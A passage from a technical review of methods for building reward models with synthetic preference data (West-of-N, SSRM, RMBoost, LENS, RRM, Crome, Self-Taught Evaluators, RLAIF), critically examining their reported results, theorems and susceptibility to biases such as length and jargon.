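Pace and colleagues attribute the gains to accurate labels and on-policy answers. There is good evidence that label quality matters. As N rose from 2 to 64, GPT-4 agreed with more of the teacher's labels and the student improved. Keeping only the pairs with the most confident labels helped further. Weak teachers produced smaller gains. With a teacher trained on pairs written to contrasting instructions, such as "coherent" and "incoherent", accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 61.1%.

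On-policy answers may help because a reward model should be better at ranking answers like those it was trained on. The policy was orders of magnitude more likely to generate the West-of-N answers than the ones in the human dataset, which came from other models. Discarding the pairs that the policy was least likely to generate raised accuracy on the human labels less than filtering by confidence did, but it led to better best-of-64 choices. Plain self-training also used on-policy answers but lowered accuracy, so on-policy answers don't make up for bad labels.

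Repeating the procedure had mixed effects. In the second round, the first student became the teacher and labelled answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on held-out human labels fell from 72.5% to 71.5%, but the best-of-64 win rate rose from 90.4% to 91.2% with the judge trained on human labels and from 75.0% to 80.8% with GPT-4 as the judge.

These results can be consistent, because the two tests use different answers. The held-out human labels cover answers from older models, while the best-of-64 test uses answers from the current policy. A reward model can get worse at judging the older models' answers while getting better at judging the current policy's, and only the latter matters for training the policy. But the rise of 0.8 points is within the margin of error, so nearly all of the evidence for this comes from GPT-4. The reward model could also have moved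 away from the annotators' preferences and towards GPT-4's. Asking people to compare the selected answers would settle the question.

Extreme pairs might also help for a reason unrelated to label errors. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a Skywork reward model supplied both the training and test labels, so every label was correct by definition. A new reward model was as accurate when trained on 2,048 pairs with 16 answers per prompt as when trained on 8,192 pairs with two answers per prompt. Pairing the best answer with the worst also beat pairing it with a random answer when pairs were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. The smaller dataset does not necessarily take less compute to produce, since it requires 32,768 answers and the larger one only 16,384.

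### Keeping only confident pseudo-labels

Self-training can also work on answers that already exist. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called SSRM, which starts with a large collection of pairs and trains a reward model on the labels for a small part of it. The reward model predicts the winner of every other pair, and the method keeps the predictions with a probability of at least 80%. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the original language model on the true labels and the kept pseudo-labels, and repeat this for three rounds.

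The threshold is necessary because training a reward model on all of its own predictions would only reinforce them. Keeping just the high-confidence predictions extends the model's most reliable judgments to new prompts. More pairs pass the threshold in later rounds, and in the third round with Llama 3 8B, pseudo-labels made up 88% of the training data.

The collection combined eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs, labelled partly by people and partly by AI judges. The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench and on its section of trick questions.

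| Language model | Training labels | RewardBench average | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | One sixteenth of the labels | 68.8% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | One sixteenth, plus pseudo-labels | 84.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | One quarter of the labels | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | All the labels | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B | One quarter of the labels | 52.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2B | One quarter, plus pseudo-labels | 62.5% | 35.7% |
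| Gemma 2B | All the labels | 65.8% | 37.5% |

Pseudo-labels improved the Llama model about as much as another 131,000 true labels. On-policy answers can't explain this gain, since the answers came from existing datasets. Broader coverage of prompts probably explains more of it. The model's accuracy rose from 76% to 94% on reasoning questions and from 62% to 86% on safety questions.

The trick questions help to separate overfitting from annotator bias. With few labels, the Llama model got most of these questions wrong, but adding more labels of the same kind corrected much of this, and so did adding pseudo-labels. The smaller Gemma model stayed well below the 50% expected from guessing, even with all the labels, and pseudo-labels didn't help. This is consistent with an inherited bias, but He and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that the ordinary chat questions tend to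 favour long answers and the trick questions simple ones, and that a small model can't learn both patterns.

One of their results is harder to explain. PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion weights, labelled a separate dataset and then learned only from those labels. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 40% to 89%. The researchers suggest that its original training lacked safety data, but new prompts alone don't explain how a model that got most safety questions wrong could learn from its own labels to get most of them right.

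He and colleagues acknowledge that a weak initial model could spread its errors through later rounds, but expect the confidence threshold to limit this. The threshold should remove many low-confidence labels, but not a consistent bias. A reward model that has learned to favour length will be most confident when one answer is much longer than the other, so those pairs will pass the threshold.

Newer methods refine how they choose pseudo-labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) uses reward models that write out their reasoning and filters their pseudo-labels by confidence and format, keeping about 500,000 of 750,000 examples in each of three rounds. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines a model's current prediction with the average of its earlier ones, which should make the labels more stable. *PerSPL* (2026) learns each user's preferences separately. It sets the confidence levels using only true labels and restarts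 the reward model from random weights each round, which should keep errors from accumulating in the weights. A shared bias could survive all of these checks, because a biased model can be confident and consistent.

### Writing an answer to fit the label

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, avoid the need for a teacher by choosing the label before generating the second answer. A language model writes one answer to a prompt. The method then picks "better" or "worse" at random, and the model writes a second answer that differs from the first in that direction. The instructions list specific qualities to change. For a summary, the model might make the second answer worse by leaving out a main point and getting a fact wrong. An AI judge can then check the pairs. It disagreed with about 25% of the labels, and the researchers dropped those pairs.

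The method accepts less natural answers in exchange for fewer wrong labels. Shen and colleagues analyse this by treating synthetic training as training on real data with the wrong weights. A real pair should count once. For a second answer written to order, the effective weight is

P(answer | prompt, first answer, chosen label, instructions) / P(answer | prompt)

Suppose 2% of ordinary summaries misstate someone's age, but 10% of deliberately altered ones do. Pairs with that error then get five times the weight they should. When an AI judge labels natural answers, the distortion comes from wrong labels instead. If annotators would choose a label 5% of the time and the judge always chooses it, the pair with that label gets 20 times the weight it should.

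The derivation leaves out the chance that annotators would reject a constructed label. The stated justification is that swapping the order of the two answers makes both labels equally common overall, but swapping doesn't make the label on a particular pair correct. The derivation in effect assumes that the language model always succeeds in making an answer better or worse, and the 25% rejection rate suggests that it often doesn't.

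The experiments used the large language model PaLM 2-L to generate data, and also tested West-of-N. The tasks were answering questions from Wikipedia passages and summarising Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy on held-out human labels for three of Google's smaller models.

| Reward model | Task | Human labels only | With West-of-N | With RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 | Questions | 63.7% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
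| Gemini Nano-2 | Questions | 67.6% | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| PaLM 2-XXS | Questions | 70.3% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Gemini Nano-1 | Summaries | 74.6% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gemini Nano-2 | Summaries | 80.5% | 80.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2-XXS | Summaries | 71.5% | 71.1% | 72.7% |

RMBoost helped in every case, by about 1 to 5 points. West-of-N made almost no difference on summaries and made results worse on questions. Pace and colleagues had reported much better results for West-of-N, but under different conditions. Here, the reward models already had all the human labels, and the synthetic answers came from PaLM 2-L rather than the policy. The failure is consistent with the idea that West-of-N needs on-policy answers, but it could also mean that the original gains were specific to one set-up.

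Individual differences in the table may be unreliable. Nearly all the scores for these three models are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests each test used only 256 pairs, although the smallest test set contained 1,272. In that case, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about five points. Comparisons between scores on the same pairs would be somewhat more precise, and RMBoost's consistency across models is still evidence in its favour.

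When Shen and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with a simple request for a "good" or "bad" response, Nano-1's accuracy on questions fell to 63.7%, the same as with human labels alone. The prompts for this task also contained a human-written reference answer, so part of the gain may come from additional human work. Skipping the AI judge's check made little difference.

Synthetic pairs usually made up 30% to 50% of the mixture. In a pilot study on questions, using seven synthetic pairs for each human pair lowered accuracy. Training on synthetic pairs alone generally did worse than training on human ones. The constructed winners for the question task were usually longer than the losers, much as in the human data. Shen and colleagues think this similarity partly explains the method's success, but if annotators overrate length, the synthetic pairs would reinforce that bias.

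### New pairs without new text

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create pairs without generating any answer text. Their method, LENS, works on the 4,096 numbers in a language model's final internal state after it reads a prompt and an answer. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress these to 16 numbers and to reconstruct the original state from them. Training also pushes the compressed versions of winning and losing answers apart.

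LENS makes a new pair by adding random noise to the 16 numbers for a winner and for a loser, then expanding both back to 4,096 numbers. The new winner and loser keep the labels of the originals. LENS trains a second small network to score these internal states and leaves the language model unchanged.

Tao and colleagues used LENS to expand 1,000 human-labelled pairs from HH or TL;DR to eight times that number. They trained a reward model on the expanded set, used it to choose the best of 16 answers, and scored the chosen answers with a Skywork reward model. The average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20 on HH and from 0.78 to 1.48 on TL;DR. Generating and labelling new answers as text reached at most 1.93 on HH and 1.23 on TL;DR, even though the reward model that labelled them was trained on over 100,000 human-labelled pairs. On HH, the text method took 5.2 hours and LENS took 0.4.

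In one example, a Reddit user regrets taking so long to read *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The reward model trained on the original pairs chose a summary that trailed off into a made-up heading for readers' comments, while the one trained with LENS chose a clean sentence. Such improvements don't require new information about what people want, since the original labels may already favour clean summaries. The compression step seems important, because adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers barely helped.

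The method comes with two theorems. The first limits how much the noise can shrink the score gap between winner and loser:

new gap ≥ original gap − 2L(Gt + e)^α

The gaps are those given by the best possible scoring function for the original preference data. L and α describe how sharply that function can change, and G describes how sharply the reconstructed state can change. The size of the noise is t, and e is the largest error in reconstructing any original state. With the noise level in the experiments, t is about 0.64 at 95% confidence. If L, G and α are all 1, and e is taken to be the average measured reconstruction error of 0.83, the gap could shrink by about 3. The theorem would then guarantee the right order only for pairs that start with a gap of more than 3, where at least 95% of people prefer the winner. This estimate is rough because the real constants may be larger or smaller,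 and the largest reconstruction error is bound to exceed the average.

The second theorem asks when added pairs reduce the reward model's error. Expanding N original pairs to kN pairs reduces sampling error but adds errors from imperfect reconstruction. With the constants that Tao and colleagues estimated, the upper limit on the error changes by a factor of about

√(1/k) + [(k − 1)/k] × 0.37 × N^0.24

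The paper concludes that a large enough expansion helps if there are more than about 66 original pairs. But the derivation reverses an inequality. The factor N^0.24 grows with N, so the condition holds for fewer than about 66 pairs. With more original data, sampling error falls faster than reconstruction error, so the synthetic pairs become worse relative to the original ones. At N = 1,000 and k = 8, as in the main experiments, the bound on the error doubles.

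LENS may still work with 1,000 pairs, because the second theorem compares upper limits on the errors, which can be far above the actual errors. In the experiments, the method helped with anywhere from 100 to 50,000 original pairs. The case for it therefore rests on the experiments rather than the theorem.

### Whether the tests could expose a shared bias

None of the four methods uses information that is sure to correct the annotators' errors. West-of-N and SSRM pass on the judgements of a trained teacher model, LENS copies existing labels to nearby points, and RMBoost relies on a language model's standard for a good answer. Whether a test would reveal a bias that the synthetic data shares with the annotators depends on how the test differed from the training data.

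| Method | Test prompts | Source of the test labels | Answers in the test | Could it expose a bias shared with annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West-of-N | New, from the same datasets | The same annotators, a judge trained on their labels, and GPT-4 | The dataset's own, and new ones from the policy | Only through GPT-4 |
| SSRM | From a different benchmark | The benchmark's own labels | Collected from several benchmarks | Partly, through the trick questions |
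| RMBoost | New, from the same datasets | The same sources as in training, and a judge trained on their labels | The dataset's own, and new ones from the starting policy | No |
| LENS | New, from the same datasets | A Skywork reward model, and GPT-4 in one comparison | New ones from Llama 3.1 8B | Only if those graders don't share it |

A reward model that shares its annotators' bias scores better on their labels, so a better model can score lower on tests that use those labels. RMBoost's labels don't come from a teacher trained on the annotators' choices, so it could in principle correct the annotators' bias, but its measured accuracy would then fall.

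Using GPT-4 or a Skywork model as the grader avoids this problem, but these models may have biases of their own. In the West-of-N experiments, Pace and colleagues noticed that reward models trained with PaLM 2's labels did unusually well when GPT-4 was the judge, and suspected that GPT-4 was biased in their favour. They used different language models for labelling and grading to limit such bias, but two language models can still have similar biases.

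The West-of-N experiments discarded half of the human labels. Those labels would have been suitable for residual correction, but that could only have made the teacher agree more closely with the annotators.

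## Experiments with synthetic pairs designed to remove shortcuts

A developer who suspects that a reward model relies on a shortcut can create preference pairs that contradict it. The developer usually changes one feature of an answer, such as its length, keeps everything else the same, and labels the pair according to whether the change makes the answer better, worse or neither. Researchers call the edited answer a counterfactual, and adding such pairs to the training data is counterfactual augmentation.

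### How an added pair changes the loss

Suppose users ask how to get red wine out of a carpet. In the training data, the more accurate answer is always the longer one, and annotators prefer it 80% of the time. A reward model gives an answer *a* points for being more accurate and *b* points for being longer, so the score gap is *a* + *b*. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when *a* + *b* = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This minimum is the same whether all 1.39 points are for accuracy or all are for length, so the data doesn't favour rewarding accuracy over rewarding length.

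The developer now pads an accurate answer with repetition and adds the original and padded versions as a pair with a tie label. The loss on a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

Both answers are equally accurate, so the gap is b. The tie loss is 0.92 if b is 1.39 and 0.69 if b is 0. Crediting accuracy now gives a lower total loss without raising the loss on the original pairs.

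That example assumed annotators cared only about accuracy. If they also favour length, the added pairs conflict with their labels. In the earlier case, a 60% preference for the longer of two equally good answers produced a gap of 0.405. Adding one tie for every original pair lowers the longer answer's share to 55% and halves the gap. More ties shrink the gap further but never eliminate it. The developer can instead add pairs in which the shorter answer is labelled the winner. One such pair for every five originals removes the gap completely, but one for every original pushes it to −0.85, so the reward model penalises length more strongly than it previously rewarded it.

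These calculations assume that the reward model treats edited answers like any others. A flexible reward model might learn to recognise a particular language model's padding and penalise only that padding.

### Five biases named in advance

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness pairs were mostly about language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those.

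All four reward models in the experiment were trained on the same public Skywork dataset. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the one with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21%. The models and people chose answers with lists at similarly high rates. Sycophancy was a bigger problem for three commercial language models acting as judges, which chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

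Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for trained reward models and −0.12 for people. To find the source of this difference, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was a list, it was labelled the winner 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances like these.

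That explanation fits jargon, but it fits the other features less well. Lists had the biggest imbalance, yet the reward models' preferences on lists matched people's. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training labels were close to those in the new human judgements, so the labels don't readily explain why the reward models scored longer and vaguer answers higher.

To correct the biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the existing reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes mixing in a few ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

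| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the answer with the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

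Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. Disagreement may have risen for lists and sycophancy because the reward models started at or below the human rate, so training pushed them too low, as in the carpet example. General accuracy, measured on the original RewardBench, hardly changed after training on a single feature and fell by about 0.9% after training on length, jargon and vagueness together.

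These training pairs differ in more than one feature, because the winner was already the better answer before GPT-4o changed the loser. The labels are therefore fairly likely to be correct, but a reward model can often rank such a pair correctly without changing how it treats jargon. All the pairs also push the model's treatment of jargon in the same direction. GPT-4o edited both the training and test pairs, mostly from the same instructions, so the gains may be smaller for jargon that people write.

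### Using edits to find suspect pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactuals to decide how much each original pair should count. Fixed rules strip headings, bullet points, filler and confident phrasing from the winning answer, or shorten it if it is much longer than the loser. The method then checks how far the edit moves the current score gap. If the winner's lead drops from 1.5 to 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.6, and there is an extra penalty if the winner falls behind. The pair's weight in the loss is

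weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

so this pair would count 0.4 times as much as usual. The method recalculates the weights as training goes on.

The researchers trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench. The wrong answers in its hard section have the more elaborate style. Accuracy on that section rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Since guessing scores 50%, the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one gained 0.1.

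When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score dropped to 66.4, below the 69.0 from ordinary training. They argue that a reward model can't be used to identify pairs that teach shortcuts before it has learned any.

Training on the edited pairs as well, with the edited answer still labelled the winner, lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4, or to 73.8 when those pairs were given more weight. This is possibly because the edits sometimes remove useful content. The checks require maths and code edits to keep all the numbers and most of the wording, but require only 55% overlap with the original for ordinary chat answers. A bad edit does less harm with reweighting, since at worst a good pair counts for less. But reweighting adds no evidence against a shortcut, so it probably can't remove one that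 appears in most of the data.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Both of these methods need a list of suspects. Developers may not think of every shortcut, such as the styles of particular answering models that reward models picked up from PRISM. An earlier method, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RRM*, needs neither a list nor any rewriting. It borrows answers from other prompts in the dataset and labels them by two rules:

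- An answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one.
- Two borrowed answers tie.

An answer about carpets therefore beats one about tax returns, even if the tax answer is longer and has more headings. The researchers point out that if the winning answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by picking the longer answer. This works much less well when the data includes borrowed answers.

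The method assumes that a preference label depends on how well each answer serves the prompt and on artefacts unrelated to the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that the added labels don't depend on artefacts, but this doesn't establish their claim that training on the enlarged dataset removes the influence of artefacts. The original pairs are still in the data, so that influence can shrink without disappearing. A reward model could fit both sets of labels by ignoring headings in off-topic answers and rewarding them in relevant ones. The method also doesn't address sycophancy directly, because whether an answer flatters the user depends on the prompt.

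The researchers started with 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets and added pairs with answers borrowed from other prompts, keeping only those that an ordinary reward model judged poorly, for a total of 2.4 million pairs. Training on the larger set raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from trick questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, and safety, where it rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

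A policy trained with DPO on the new reward model's labels wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. ODIN, a method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% on the adjusted measure, so dealing with length alone would have produced much of the gain. Leaving out the ties made little difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the first rule.

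The researchers also planted a shortcut by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with borrowed answers picked answers containing the phrase less often. This is good evidence about unknown biases, because the phrase was certainly worthless and the method used no information about it.

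### Editing answers along named qualities

Borrowed answers mainly teach a reward model to tell relevant text from irrelevant text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes a method called Crome that also teaches finer distinctions. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt and its two answers and names five qualities that matter, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites the losing answer to improve one quality at a time and the winning answer to make one quality worse. Crome labels each improved version as better than its original and each degraded version as worse. It also takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, attaches an unrelated question to each pair and labels the pair a tie.

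*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the effect of spurious features and Crome as strengthening the effect of real ones. Crome edits only the qualities that should count, so it doesn't need a list of biases.

The method's causal model assumes that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the answer's real qualities, and that this relationship would stay the same with different annotators or answering models. It also assumes that spurious features may correlate with quality, but that this correlation can change. If an edit changes one quality and leaves every spurious feature alone, the two answers have the same length and format, so length and format can't explain the label. A theorem in the preprint shows that the error in the learned weights then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features.

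However, the theorem assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits often change both, for instance when a clearer answer is also longer, and they use the ties to counteract this. But the ties leave the same loophole as in RRM. The researchers write that ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, so a relevant answer can still score higher for having them.

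The table shows results for three reward models that compare two answers side by side. All three are built on Gemma 2 9B and were trained on versions of UltraFeedback.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| Original RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Trick questions | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
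| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |

In the preprint, Crome beats RRM by up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. In the published version, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) give 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1, averaged over three training runs. The gain ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points across three base models and two types of reward model, and in three of these six cases Crome did worse than RRM on trick questions. On RewardBench 2, Crome improved factual accuracy and safety but did worse than even the ordinary reward model on maths and following precise instructions.

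Crome scored slightly lower than the others on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and higher almost everywhere else, as one would expect from a reward model that has dropped a shortcut that predicts its training labels. The paper describes that dataset, UltraFeedback, as human preference data, but GPT-4 provided its ratings. These results are about removing shortcuts learned from AI labels, and human annotators' biases may be harder or easier to remove.

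### Robustness tests and ablations

reWordBench alters RewardBench questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as adding typos or paraphrasing. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations, by 9.1 points on average in the main comparison. Three of the 23, which put jailbreak instructions in front of a risky request, account for more than half of that average. The gain on paraphrased text was 5.6 points. When the test added the losing code after the winning code and vice versa, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM.

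A more direct test of length bias used RewardBench questions on which the right answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome got 83% of these right, compared with 68% for RRM and 64% for the ordinary reward model. Some of the short right answers are probably refusals of harmful requests, so part of this gain may overlap with the safety gain. Policies trained on Crome's labels still wrote long answers, averaging 3,445 characters, compared with 3,572 with the ordinary reward model. Their length-adjusted win rate was 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model.

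Srivastava and colleagues tested other explanations for Crome's gains. Giving RRM up to 50% more data to match Crome's cost didn't help, so the amount of data isn't the reason. Crome also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash itself by 2.9 points on RewardBench, so it wasn't simply copying Gemini's judgements. Gemini's knowledge still seems to matter, since Crome's score dropped from 87.8% to 85.2% when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, did the editing.

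They also report that adding ties improved robustness over the quality edits alone, whereas ties had hardly mattered for RRM's policies. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench results. The best reWordBench results came from ties made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. Both answers in these ties are relevant, so the loophole is smaller.

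### Who decides what counts as quality

The main objection to Crome is that a language model decides what makes an answer good, and its edits also change other things. In one example from the preprint that shows both problems, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter. Including format is reasonable because the user asked for a table, but it means that Crome can also teach a reward model to value formatting, which the paper elsewhere treats as spurious.

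The edit that improves accuracy also makes the answer longer, so a reward model could learn from this pair to prefer longer answers. The edit that is supposed to harm only conciseness also makes the answer less accurate, because it adds a claim that cleared land reflects more sunlight right after a sentence saying that it reflects less. A language model checks every edit for unintended changes. It rejected one of the ten edits in the example but passed both of these.

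Srivastava and colleagues also replaced the qualities Gemini chose with a fixed list of superficial ones, such as emoji, length and the use of the passive voice. The resulting reward model did much worse. This shows that the choice of qualities matters, but not that Gemini's choices match what people want.

RRM largely avoids the objection. Even a losing answer almost always suits its prompt better than an answer to a different question, so RRM's labels are very reliable. However, they carry little information about quality beyond relevance. DynaCF uses fixed rules instead of a language model, but someone still has to decide that headings and confident phrasing are superficial.

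Only Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people whether the features they varied made answers worse. People mostly said that lists did not, so a developer who had assumed that lists were padding would have corrected a bias that wasn't there. But these judgements were about test pairs, and neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Srivastava and colleagues report having people check the rewritten answers used for training. Having people judge a few hundred of those comparisons would give a fair idea of how many labels are wrong.

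## Experiments that replace human labels with synthetic ones

Some researchers have trained models without any human preference labels and compared them with models trained on human labels. A fair comparison is hard because the datasets usually differ in more than their labels.

### A judge trained on answers to the wrong question

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a language model to judge pairs of answers using only labels determined by how each pair was made. They took 20,582 reasoning prompts from chatbot users. For each prompt, the language model Mixtral wrote a normal answer, which was labelled the winner. Mixtral then changed the prompt into a closely related one and wrote a good answer to that, which was labelled the loser. If the user asks how to descale a kettle, the losing answer might be excellent advice on descaling a coffee machine.

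The judge was Llama 3 70B, which read both answers, wrote out its reasoning and named a winner. Mixtral judged every pair 15 times in the first round, and the latest version of the judge did so in each later round. For each pair, the researchers kept one judgement that named the right winner, or dropped the pair if there were none. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the kept judgements and used it as the judge for the next round. A better judge gets more of the difficult pairs right, so more of them can enter the training data.

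Over five rounds, accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The researchers also trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human annotations, and reported 85.6% accuracy. But that was after a single round, and further rounds of training on HelpSteer2 also helped.

| Rounds of training | Synthetic pairs | Human-labelled HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4% | 75.4% |
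| 1 | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 88.3% | not reported |

After the same number of rounds, the two differ by at most two points. An ordinary reward model that Nvidia built from Llama 3 70B and HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The synthetic pairs, which nobody had to judge, therefore did about as well as 10,000 human annotations.

Most of the gain came from trick questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, and safety, where it rose from 69.2% to 91.5%. Reasoning improved only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although all the training prompts were reasoning prompts. The trick questions come mostly from LLMBar, where many wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction, much as the rejected answers in the training data do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on the kind of mistake that the benchmark tests. Malik and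 colleagues also created the off-topic answers in RewardBench 2 by responding to a slightly different instruction.

The judge improved less when tested against human labels. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, although GPT-4 reached only 79.1%, so there may have been little room to improve. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences, so the judge wasn't entirely independent of human feedback.

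Newer models have beaten these scores. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on 22,000 synthetic pairs, rewarding correct verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the answers. Most of the rejected answers were again generated from altered prompts, and the rest were wrong answers to maths problems. J1 scored 93.3% on the original RewardBench, and EvalPlanner, an earlier model trained on the same pairs, scored 93.8%. Llama 3.3 already scored 85.4% before this training, so part of the progress since 2024 comes from a better starting model. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which uses both human and AI labels, reports 97.8%.

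Agreement with people has risen much less. On 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, J1's accuracy was 66.3%, against 65.9% for the untrained Llama. On questions with checkable answers, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. A smaller version with 8 billion weights improved more on the human votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%. Pairs in which the worse answer misreads the question or gets the sum wrong are good for teaching a judge to notice failures, but they probably teach it little about which of two adequate answers people would prefer.

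### The same pairs with human or AI labels

An earlier experiment at Google on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changed only the labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on a dataset's human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and people judged the results.

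| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels, trained on human / AI labels | Human verdict on the policy, human / AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% / 74.2% | Beat the starting policy 73% / 71% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% / 67.8% | Beat the starting policy 64% / 63% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% / 69.7% | Harmless 76% / 88% of the time |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on every task, but their policies were about as good on two tasks and better on the third. The models trained on human labels may have been more accurate partly because they had learned to predict the original annotators' habits, which wouldn't help a policy much. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared two sets of AI labels for summaries. The reward model trained on labels from a simple instruction was 77.9% accurate, and the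 one trained on labels from a detailed instruction was 74.2% accurate. People nevertheless preferred summaries from the second model's policy 59% of the time.

Training also made the policies write longer summaries, whether the labels came from human annotators or PaLM 2. The starting policy's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Adjusting for length lowered the trained policies' win rates to 61% and 59%, respectively.

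The harmlessness result is harder to interpret, partly because Lee and colleagues' raters decided only whether each answer was harmful, so a policy could do well by refusing too often. Pace and colleagues also later found that PaLM 2's labels made a reward model worse on harmlessness, according to automated judges.

Comparisons of whole datasets are less informative about labels. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same policy with DPO on 14 datasets and averaged its scores on a range of tests. UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, gave the highest average, 61.0, while the best human-labelled dataset, HH, gave 58.1. But AlpacaFarm has both a human-labelled and a GPT-4-labelled version, and these gave 56.2 and 56.9, even though the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs. Neither score was far from the 56.8 the policy had averaged before training.

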